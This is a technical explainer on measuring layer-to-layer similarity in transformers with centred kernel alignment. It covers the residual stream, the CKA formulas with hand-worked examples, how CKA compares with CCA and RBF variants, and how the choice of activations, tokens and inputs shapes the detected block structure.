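# Detecting block structure in transformer representations with centred kernel alignment

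## Layers, activations and the similarity matrix

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two layers of a neural network arrange the same set of inputs. Researchers compute it for every pair of layers and draw the results as a heatmap. The heatmap often contains bright squares, each showing a block, which is a run of consecutive layers that resemble one another more than they resemble the layers outside it. People use blocks to divide a network into stages, to choose which layers to take activations from, and to guess which layers are unnecessary.

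Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. Their architecture affects what a similarity matrix can look like, so it comes first.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, small patches in an image) and gives each token a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of content from other tokens, and then the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each vector separately. The open language model Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Many papers call a layer a "transformer block", but this report uses "block" only for the bright squares in the similarity matrix.

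Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write one layer as

$$x' = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

where $x_{l-1}$ holds the token vectors entering layer $l$ and $x_l$ holds the vectors leaving it. (Models also normalise the vectors along the way, a step the equations leave out.) Call everything the layer adds its update, $u_l$. Then $x_l = x_{l-1} + u_l$, and unrolling this back to the initial token vectors $x_0$ gives

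$$x_l = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_l$$

This running sum is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer removes it. They report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads remove information by adding its negative to the stream.

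The residual stream after layer 21 is the stream after layer 20 plus layer 21's update. Where that update is small relative to the stream it is added to, the two streams are nearly the same vectors, whatever the update does. Neighbouring layers in a transformer can therefore score as similar in the matrix even when they compute different things.

### Comparing arrangements rather than coordinates

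To compare layers, one runs a fixed set of inputs through the model and records each layer's activations in an activation matrix with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per dimension. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a layer's representation as this matrix. In a language model, a row may stand for a whole text or a single token. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of language models and grammars, stacks every token position of every evaluation sequence into one matrix. The rows must be in the same order at every layer, because only a row's position identifies the text or token it stands for.

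Comparing two layers column by column makes no sense in most networks. The layers may have different widths, and even when they don't, neuron 7 in one layer has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the next. A feature may also be spread over many neurons.

The case against comparing layers dimension by dimension is less clear-cut in a transformer, because the residual stream has the same d everywhere and its seventh dimension after layer 5 is the same slot of the same running sum as its seventh dimension after layer 6. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual dimensions are therefore arbitrary, but the rotation is the same for all layers, so it does not by itself rule out comparing two of them. The comparison can mislead because a model may express similar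 content in different directions at different depths. The logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations as if they were final ones, assumes that layers share coordinates. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the logit lens's readouts from earlier layers as uninterpretable, and corrects for the change in representation with a separate linear map for each layer.

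CKA avoids this difficulty by comparing the relations between inputs instead of their coordinates. Suppose three inputs have activations (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2) at one layer, and another layer has the same points rotated by 90 degrees, giving (0, 3), (−1, 3) and (−2, 0). The first column is 3, 3, 0 in one layer and 0, −1, −2 in the other, so a column-by-column comparison would show little similarity. But in both layers, the inner product is 9 for the first and second inputs, 0 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. The lengths are also unchanged, so the relations among the three inputs are identical in the two layers.

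The Gram matrix contains the inner products between all pairs of rows. It is n × n whatever the width of the layer, so two Gram matrices from the same inputs always have the same shape. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) measures the similarity between every pair of examples within each representation, then compares the two patterns of similarity. Neuroscientists had already used this idea to compare brain areas. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices after centring.

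A high CKA score means that two layers arrange the inputs alike, but, as *Unraveling Syntax* notes, it does not identify which features they share. A measure that depends on the coordinates can also give a different matrix. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compare the layers of vision transformers (ViTs), which process images, by taking the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at two layers. A rotation between the layers would lower that similarity but leave CKA unchanged.

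### Reading the matrix

Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives the similarity matrix. Layers run from input to output along both axes, and the entry in row i and column j is the CKA between layers i and j, as Nguyen (2021) explains in the short illustrated guide *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal is all ones because each layer matches itself perfectly. A 36-layer model therefore has 630 distinct pairs of layers to compare. The colour bar is worth checking first, because a scale that runs from 0.9 to 1 can produce crisp squares even when every entry is above 0.9.

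The simplest pattern is a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance. Layer 10 closely resembles layers 9 and 11, resembles layer 14 somewhat less, and has little in common with layer 30. Layer 11 is related to layers 10, 12, 15 and 31 in the same way. The representations change steadily, with no natural boundary between groups of layers, so a fading band contains no blocks even though every layer in it resembles its neighbours.

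When the matrix has several squares along the diagonal, the distance between two layers is no longer a good guide to their similarity. Suppose layers 8 to 15 form a block. Layers 8 and 15 are seven steps apart, yet they score almost as high as layers 8 and 9. Layers 15 and 16 are adjacent but score lower, which marks a boundary between blocks. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, found this kind of pattern in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, with several compartments, including two large ones in the middle of the network. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a simpler division, with the early-to-middle layers in one group and the late layers in another. Real matrices often fall somewhere between a band and a row of squares, with soft edges, so block structure is often a matter of degree.

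Sometimes a single square takes up much of the matrix. Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar when they made a ten-layer image network deeper by repeating its layers. At eight times the depth, more than half of the network closely resembled the last layer. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through, and the network's average accuracy was 91.3%, against 93.9% at the original depth. In this case, the square coincided with layers that added little. But a similar pattern can also appear in a model that works well. Goel and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's similarity scores are much the same throughout, except at its first and last layers.

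A checkerboard pattern in the similarity matrix usually comes from the choice of which activations to plot. Networks with residual connections have two kinds: the running sum after each addition, and the intermediate results inside the branch that computes the next addition. The sums resemble each other more than they resemble the intermediate results, so bright and dark cells alternate when both kinds are plotted in one matrix in network order. Kornblith and colleagues saw this pattern in a ResNet (a convolutional image network with residual connections) of depth 62, and then plotted the two kinds separately.

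Transformers show a similar pattern. In the same paper's comparison of separately trained translation encoders, attention outputs resembled other attention outputs more than MLP outputs, and MLP outputs resembled other MLP outputs more than attention outputs. Sampling many points inside each layer would probably produce something similar. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, record 11 sites per layer. A 32-layer model would therefore give a matrix with 352 rows, and much of its fine detail could reflect the type of site rather than depth.

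### Two meanings of "block structure"

The term "block structure" comes from Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They trained ResNets of increasing width and depth on standard image datasets. In the larger networks, the similarity matrix contained a large square, mostly in the later layers, formed by a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. Narrower networks also developed the square when trained on less data, which suggests that it depends on the network's capacity relative to its data, not its absolute size. The square appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. Its layers shared one dominant direction of variation. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen and Raghu (2022) traced this direction to a small group of inputs.

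In papers on transformers, "block structure" usually means a division of the network's whole depth into a few contiguous phases. Jacobs and colleagues describe vision transformers this way. *CAST* (2025), a method for analysing what transformer layers do, divides them into an early, a middle and a late phase. Blocks in this sense are identified by the contrast between them. They need not be especially large or uniform, and their presence doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the network.

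Evidence about one kind of block structure doesn't automatically apply to the other. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the pictures are alike and partly because the later papers cite the earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues present their phases as an echo of the findings in residual networks. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some layers inside their large square with little loss of accuracy, but this doesn't show that the middle phase of a language model can be deleted. Jacobs and colleagues found that they could swap layers within a phase of one vision transformer and preserve its accuracy, whereas swaps between phases made the model collapse. This doesn't show that the layers in an oversized ResNet's square are interchangeable. A transformer can also have a block of the 2020 kind, created by one dominant direction, but that has to be checked in the particular model.

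### From kernel alignment to transformers

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Cristianini and colleagues proposed a measure of agreement between kernels in 2002, and Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh built learning algorithms on the centred version in 2012. For inner products, the centred score equals a coefficient that statisticians had been using since the 1970s. Kornblith and colleagues applied CKA to neural networks in 2019. They tested whether similarity measures could match each layer of a network to its counterpart in another network of the same design, trained from a different random starting point. On ten small image networks, linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, the family of methods then in favour.

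The appendix of "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also covers transformers, where CKA lost its advantage over other measures. For activations taken after the residual addition, linear CKA matched 73.6% of sublayers correctly, while one form of canonical correlation matched 95.2%. The evidence for using CKA as the default measure therefore comes more from convolutional networks than from the residual stream of transformers.

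The name "block structure" followed in 2020, and in 2021 Nguyen still listed as an open question whether the phenomenon occurs outside image classification. Researchers had meanwhile begun applying similarity measures to language models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who used CKA to track how layers settle during training, cite work from 2020 that compares model families and work from 2021 that compares fine-tuned models. By late 2026, Goel and colleagues were using the matrix to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, and Lee and colleagues were using it as the starting point for locating layers connected with mathematical reasoning.

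### What a user has to settle

The first question about a bright square in a transformer's matrix is whether it is a real block, because algorithms that search for blocks often return them where none exist. *HAWK* (2026), another paper on speculative decoding, searches over all ways of cutting a model's layers into exactly three contiguous regions and keeps the best. This procedure returns three regions even if the matrix shows only a smoothly fading band, so its output is not evidence that the model has three phases. It is adequate for the paper's purpose, which is to spread a choice of layers over the model's depth.

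A real block may still have a trivial cause. *HAWK* reports that in one small vision-language model, a single dimension carried most of the variance from layer 11 onward, and the CKA between any two adjacent layers from there to layer 28 was 1.000. The paper removes the 32 highest-variance dimensions before computing the scores it relies on. Extreme activations on a few inputs could produce a similar block, as could a residual stream that mostly carries earlier content forward.

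*CAST* infers differences in computation from the similarity matrix alone, taking sharp changes in CKA as confirmation that the phases perform fundamentally different operations. Jacobs and colleagues are more careful, I think rightly, because layers can reach similar representations by different computations, and layers that do equivalent work can produce representations that look different. They treat the blocks as a hypothesis about computation and test it by training a model that reuses a few layers repeatedly to reproduce the original model's activations.

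## How CKA scores two layers

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs. Linear CKA centres X and Y, forms their Gram matrices, multiplies the Gram matrices entry by entry, and normalises the result to give one number.

### From activations to a score

Centring means subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs. The three inputs used earlier, with activations (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2), have column means 2 and 1, so their centred rows are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ then holds the inner product of every pair of centred rows:

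$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -3 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -3 & -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before centring, the first two inputs had an inner product of 9, mostly because both lie far from zero in the same direction. After centring, the entry is 1 and reflects how the two inputs differ from the average input. The second layer's Gram matrix is $L = YY^\top$, computed in the same way.

One can also centre after forming the Gram matrix $K$, by subtracting its row means and column means and adding back its overall mean. This is $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and it gives the same result as centring beforehand. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that centring leaves all distances between inputs unchanged. Without centring, if the rows of each layer share a large common vector, every entry of both Gram matrices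 is large and nearly equal, so the two layers look alike. Centring is also the main difference between CKA and representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that the two largely coincide once the older method includes centring.

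The third step multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adds up the products. Two inputs that depart from the average in similar ways in both layers raise the sum, and so do two inputs that depart in opposite ways in both. Two inputs that are alike in one layer and opposed in the other lower it. Dividing the sum by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

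$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KL)$$

HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every number in X quadruples K, and HSIC with it. The last step removes this dependence. It takes the HSIC of each layer with itself, multiplies the two values, and divides by the square root of the product. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}$$

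Nguyen and colleagues write out each centred Gram matrix as a single list of n² numbers. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

There is a second way to compute the same score, which never forms an n × n matrix. Since $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

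Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is n − 1 times the covariance between one dimension of the first layer and one dimension of the second. So CKA also measures how strongly the dimensions of the two layers covary, by summing the squared covariances over all pairs. This sum can't be negative, so the cosine never falls below 0. A score of 0 means that no dimension of one layer is linearly correlated with any dimension of the other, though the layers may still be related nonlinearly.

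The choice between the two forms is a matter of memory. Kornblith and colleagues compared transformer encoders on 75,804 tokens, for which a single Gram matrix would have about 5.7 billion entries. The second form needs only tables as wide as the layers. (With few inputs, both forms overstate the similarity, and the debiased estimator corrects for this.)

### What the score ignores

Multiplying a layer's activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the Gram matrix, and therefore CKA, unchanged: $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Orthogonal transformations include rotations, such as the 90-degree one in the earlier example, as well as reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant has no effect on CKA either, because the normalisation cancels it.

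Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. Multiplying the second column in the three-input example by 10 gives a CKA of 0.86 between the original layer and the stretched one, even though dividing by 10 would undo the stretch. Copying a dimension has a similar effect, because a feature stored in ten identical dimensions has ten times the variance of the same feature stored in one. For reasons like these, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) warns that two representations that align exactly, by its definitions of alignment, need not have a high linear CKA score.

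CKA can change when an invertible matrix A transforms a layer's activations. The next layer begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so it can undo the transformation exactly by using the weights $A^{-1}W$ instead. This is an argument for a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the combination of dimensions in one layer that correlates best with some combination in the other. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations.

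Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps stops working when the layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs. Suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows. Adding rows to each can give square, invertible matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$ is invertible and $XA = Y$, so the measure must give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation, whatever X and Y contain.

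With three inputs, each centred column is a list of three numbers that sum to zero, and all such lists lie in one plane. Any two independent columns span that plane, so CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers that each have two independent columns, even if their values are random. Much the same happens when a language model's 4,096-dimensional layers are compared on 1,000 texts.

More inputs would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to ignoring the scale of a direction, because scale carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that agree only on these directions from two that agree only on the lowest-variance ones.

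### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test applies this argument. Their ten image networks had ten layers each and differed only in their random initialisation. The test left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about one time in nine.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
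| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalisation) | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

SVCCA and PWCCA modify CCA to make it more robust. SVCCA discards the low-variance directions before running CCA, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Neither did much better than guessing. HSIC is CKA without the final division, so comparing their scores shows the effect of that division. Without it, a layer can score highest just because its activations are large.

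The evidence from transformers is mixed. In Kornblith and colleagues' translation encoders, CCA beat linear CKA on activations taken after the residual addition, but on activations taken after the learned rescaling that precedes attention or the MLP, linear CKA matched 95.6% of sublayers and CCA 87.8%. *ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the test on BERT language models that differed only in their initialisation. CKA matched 71.7% of layers on one text collection and 76.7% on another, against 38.3% and 55.0% for PWCCA. On vision transformers, CKA matched 78.2% and 74.5%, against 47.3% and 45.5% for PWCCA.

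Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, because CCA needs many more inputs than dimensions for its correlations to be meaningful. Rahamim and Belinkov used about 5,000 word representations, while the translation encoders had fifteen times as many tokens. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also found PWCCA unreliable on BERT. It placed the seventh layers of two separately trained models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10.

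All these tests assume that layers at the same depth should match. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, note that the results of such a test are only as reliable as its assumption. One of their tests requires similarity to fall as layers get further apart within a model. That pattern is a fading band rather than a set of blocks, so a good result wouldn't show that a measure can find blocks. Matching layers across training runs is also a different task from comparing layers within a single run, so success at the first only indirectly supports using CKA for the second.

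### Which directions count

CKA doesn't treat all directions of variation equally, and the weighting can be read off from a rewritten formula. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its inputs vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Let $p_i$ be the list of the n inputs' positions along component i of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be n − 1 times the variance along that component. Let $q_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for the second layer. Then

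$$K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i p_i^\top, \qquad L = \sum_j \mu_j\, q_j q_j^\top$$

Multiplying the two sums produces a term for every pair of components, and since $\mathrm{tr}(p_i p_i^\top q_j q_j^\top) = (p_i \cdot q_j)^2$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i \mu_j\, (p_i \cdot q_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The factor $(p_i \cdot q_j)^2$ is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions on the two components. The weight $\lambda_i \mu_j$ is proportional to the product of the two variances. The mean squared correlation of CCA is the same double sum with equal weights, so the two measures differ in how they weight pairs of components. CKA gives low-variance components much less weight. If a component has a tenth of the variance of the largest one in both layers, and the layers agree on both components, the smaller one adds a hundredth as much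 to the sum.

When the first component has nearly all the variance in both layers, every other term becomes negligible and CKA approaches $(p_1 \cdot q_1)^2$. The score is then close to 1 if the two leading components order the inputs in the same way and close to 0 if they are uncorrelated, regardless of how well the rest of the two layers match.

A boundary can appear in the CKA matrix when only one of the two layers has a dominant component. Suppose the second layer spreads its variance evenly over k components, one of which is the first layer's dominant pattern. CKA is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.1 for k = 100. A layer that greatly amplified one existing direction and left all others unchanged would therefore produce a sharp drop in the matrix.

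A single extreme input can dominate the linear CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take two identical copies of a representation and move one point in one copy steadily further away. Linear CKA between the copies falls towards a limit that they calculate exactly. The limit is about 0.001 for 10,000 inputs that vary in about 100 effective dimensions, if the point had a typical length before it was moved. Moving the point need not change the network's output, because the next layer's weights may ignore the direction it moved in. If the same input is extreme in both layers, the score instead goes to 1 because the dominant components agree.

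### Four inputs by hand

A small example shows how a high score can hide a disagreement. Take four inputs and three patterns over them:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1), \quad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1), \quad w = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1)$$

(This u is a pattern over inputs and is unrelated to a layer's update $u_l$.) Each pattern has length 1 and sums to zero, so the patterns are already centred, and any two of them have an inner product of 0. Layer A has the columns 3u and v, and layer B has the columns 3u and w. Both layers separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 by a wide margin. Layer A also separates inputs 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, while layer B separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3.

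The Gram matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 & -2 & -2.5 \\ 2 & 2.5 & -2.5 & -2 \\ -2 & -2.5 & 2.5 & 2 \\ -2.5 & -2 & 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 & -2.5 & -2 \\ 2 & 2.5 & -2 & -2.5 \\ -2.5 & -2 & 2.5 & 2 \\ -2 & -2.5 & 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first rows entry by entry gives 6.25 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20.25. The other three rows give the same, for a total of 81. The first row of K multiplied by itself gives 6.25 + 4 + 4 + 6.25 = 20.5, for a total of 82, and L gives 82 as well. So

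$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{81}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{82}} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99$$

The second form of the formula is quicker to compute. The only nonzero entry of $Y^\top X$ is 3u · 3u = 9, whose square is 81. The matrices $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of $\sqrt{82}$.

The layers share only one of their two directions, u, although a CKA of 0.99 makes them look nearly identical. Without u, layer A consists of v and layer B of w. The inner product of v and w is 0, so the layers' CKA is also 0.

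The factor of 3 determines how much the disagreement lowers the CKA score. If the shared column is su instead of 3u, the score is $s^4/(s^4+1)$, which is 0.5 for s = 1, 0.94 for s = 2 and 0.99 for s = 3. CCA's mean squared correlation is 0.5 in all three cases, because it counts one shared direction out of two and ignores their sizes.

In both layers, the four inputs sit at the corners of a rectangle three units long and one unit wide. The only difference is that inputs 3 and 4, which are close neighbours, have swapped places. The CKA score of 0.99 is a fair description of the overall arrangement, but it is a poor guide to whether the layers hold the same information if the model mainly uses the distinction along the short side.

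### How much a high score can leave out

In trained networks, the small components often do matter. There is a simple formula for what happens when one deletes components from a layer and compares the result with the original. CKA is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}}$$

If the variances of a layer's principal components fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, keeping only the first component discards nearly 40% of the variance, yet the CKA score between the reduced layer and the original is still 0.96. Deleting only the first component instead gives a score of about 0.28.

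Ding and colleagues ran the deletion experiment on the last layer of BERT, removing the smallest components first. They measured how many they had to remove before a measure showed a larger difference than it did between two models trained from different seeds. CKA reached that threshold when 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations to judge the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, reached the threshold at about 85%, with the classifier at 70%. PWCCA reached it at about 55%, but it had failed the test with different seeds.

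In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. When they optimised CKA, the noise acquired the largest component of the recordings early and smaller ones only when the score was already high. In one dataset, when CKA was close to its maximum, a decoder still recovered the task information less well from the optimised noise than from the real recordings.

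They trace this to the squared variances in the formula. Normalised Bures similarity, a relative of CKA equal to the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, depends only linearly on a component's variance. It gives 0.9 for the four-input example, where CKA gives 0.99. The part in which the layers differ accounts for a tenth of their variance, and the score of 0.9 reflects this directly.

The weighting matters in practice for transformers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the top three components largely determine the CKA between neighbouring layers in LLaMA-2 chat models.

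### Replacing the inner product

Linear CKA measures the similarity of two inputs by their inner product, but any valid kernel can take its place. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel gives 1 for two identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. We fill K and L with these values, centre them as $HKH$ and $HLH$, and then compute CKA as before. Centring the columns of X instead would not change K, because it leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged.

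The width σ sets the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each layer, so that rescaling a layer still has no effect. With a fraction of 0.8, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. The similarity falls to 0.04 with a fraction of 0.4, and to almost zero with 0.2, so that only close neighbours count. On the convolutional networks, fractions of 0.4 and 0.8 matched layers about as well as linear CKA did, while 0.2 was less accurate, at 80.6%.

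With a very wide RBF kernel, CKA gives nearly the same score as linear CKA. When distances are small relative to the width σ, the exponential is close to $1 - \|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes the 1, and the centred table of squared distances, multiplied by −½, is exactly the centred table of inner products. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the difference between the two scores shrinks as the inverse square of the width. The width needed for close agreement depends on the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median distance. For the RBF kernel to add something to linear CKA, Alvarez recommends a width, in units of the median distance, below this ratio. The ratio tends to be close to 1 in high-dimensional data without outliers. Outliers raise it, which extends the range of widths at which the two kernels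 give different scores.

That makes the RBF kernel a reasonable second check on a transformer. For activations taken after the residual addition in the translation encoders, the RBF kernel with a fraction of 0.4 matched 98.1% of sublayers, while linear CKA matched 73.6%. An extreme input also has less influence on the RBF score, because its similarity to the other inputs can't go below 0 however far away it is. Davari and colleagues expect that moving points around would not lower the RBF score as it does the linear one, but they found that many of CKA's other problems persist. The RBF score also doesn't reveal the disagreement in the four-input example, where it is above 0.999 with a fraction of 0.4.

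When comparing published scores, it helps to check which version of CKA produced them. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct versions in five code repositories. These versions can give very different scores for the same data because they differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and whether the code reports the cosine or the corresponding angle. The score of 0.99 in the four-input example becomes 0.90 when converted to an angle and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

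## Choosing activations and estimating the matrix

Two people can run the same CKA code on the same model and get different matrices if they record different activations. They have to choose where in each layer to record, what counts as a row, and which inputs to use. They also need enough rows, since the ordinary formula overstates similarity when there are too few.

### Where to record

A common choice is to record the residual stream at the output of each layer, as Goel and colleagues do. The stream holds everything that later layers can read, so it is the natural place to measure when choosing which layers to take activations from. But each layer's stream includes the previous layer's, which is enough to make neighbouring layers similar.

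The alternative is to record the output of attention or of the MLP before it is added to the residual stream. These outputs contain only what the layer has just computed, so they suit questions about the layer's own computation. Attention and MLP outputs need separate matrices because their scores can be quite different. In *Unraveling Syntax*, two-layer transformers trained from 30 random starting points had an average CKA of 0.26 between their attention outputs and 0.54 between their MLP outputs on the same tokens.

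Attention and the MLP usually take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. The model divides each token's vector by its size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. CKA does not change when a whole layer is scaled by one constant, but normalisation scales each token differently, so it changes the score. Tokens with very long vectors lose their extra weight, and the learned factors stretch some dimensions relative to others. In Kornblith and colleagues' translation encoders, linear CKA matched sublayers much more reliably after normalisation than before.

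Recording before normalisation captures the running sum, while recording after it captures what the next layer works with. A block that appears at only one of these sites probably depends on the lengths of the vectors or on the learned factors. It also helps to check the last layer's output, because if the software returns it after the model's final normalisation and returns all the others before, that difference alone can produce a boundary at the end of the matrix.

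### What counts as a row

Using every token, as *Unraveling Syntax* and Lee and colleagues do, gives the most rows. But much of the variation between rows then reflects differences between words, especially in early layers, and frequent tokens such as commas add many similar rows. The first token of each text often has activations so extreme that it may be worth excluding.

Using only the last token gives one row per text, so a thousand texts give only a thousand rows. But in a model that reads from left to right, only the last token has access to the whole text, so it suits comparisons of how layers represent texts or questions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the last token to compare the same abstract rules written in two vocabularies that share no words.

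Some studies select tokens in other ways. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes CKA on selected positions in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, so its scores depend on both the step and the position. Goel and colleagues keep the 30% of tokens where the model's next-token predictions are least certain. They cut these into runs of 32 and average across runs and conversations, which leaves 32 rows per layer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses only the tokens that the model generates, taking either the last one or the average of them all.

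Averaging over a text has a less obvious problem. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a direction μ shared by all tokens plus independent noise of size σ. The average over a text of m tokens is then

$$\bar h = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise of a fixed typical size. Longer texts lie closer to μ, and therefore closer to one another, whatever they are about. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52–75% of the variation in how much closer other programming languages seemed to Python than to each other, as measured by the cosine similarity of averaged vectors.

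Mitra and Kumar recommend computing CKA on tokens instead, which avoids the averaging. They also wrongly describe CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear map, but their recommendation doesn't depend on this. If CKA is computed on averaged texts, centring removes μ but not the effect of length. Under their model, a text of 10 tokens still lies about three times as far from μ as a text of 100 tokens, so the inner product of two short texts is typically ten times that of two long ones. CKA multiplies the inner products from two layers, so the short pair counts a hundred times as much. Real tokens in a text are correlated, which makes the effect weaker. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens removes the effect of length.

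### Which inputs

The choice of inputs can change the matrix a great deal. Lee and colleagues used CKA matrices to find the run of layers whose place in the model's organisation changed most during reasoning training. They tested six pairs of models, first with 87 problems from the MATH collection and then with problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The run found with the 2024 AIME problems overlapped the original run in only two of the six pairs, and the run found with the 2025 problems overlapped it in none. Since results can vary this much even between sets of mathematics problems, a boundary found on one set of texts needs checking on another. In image networks, a block can even vanish when the inputs shift away from the training data.

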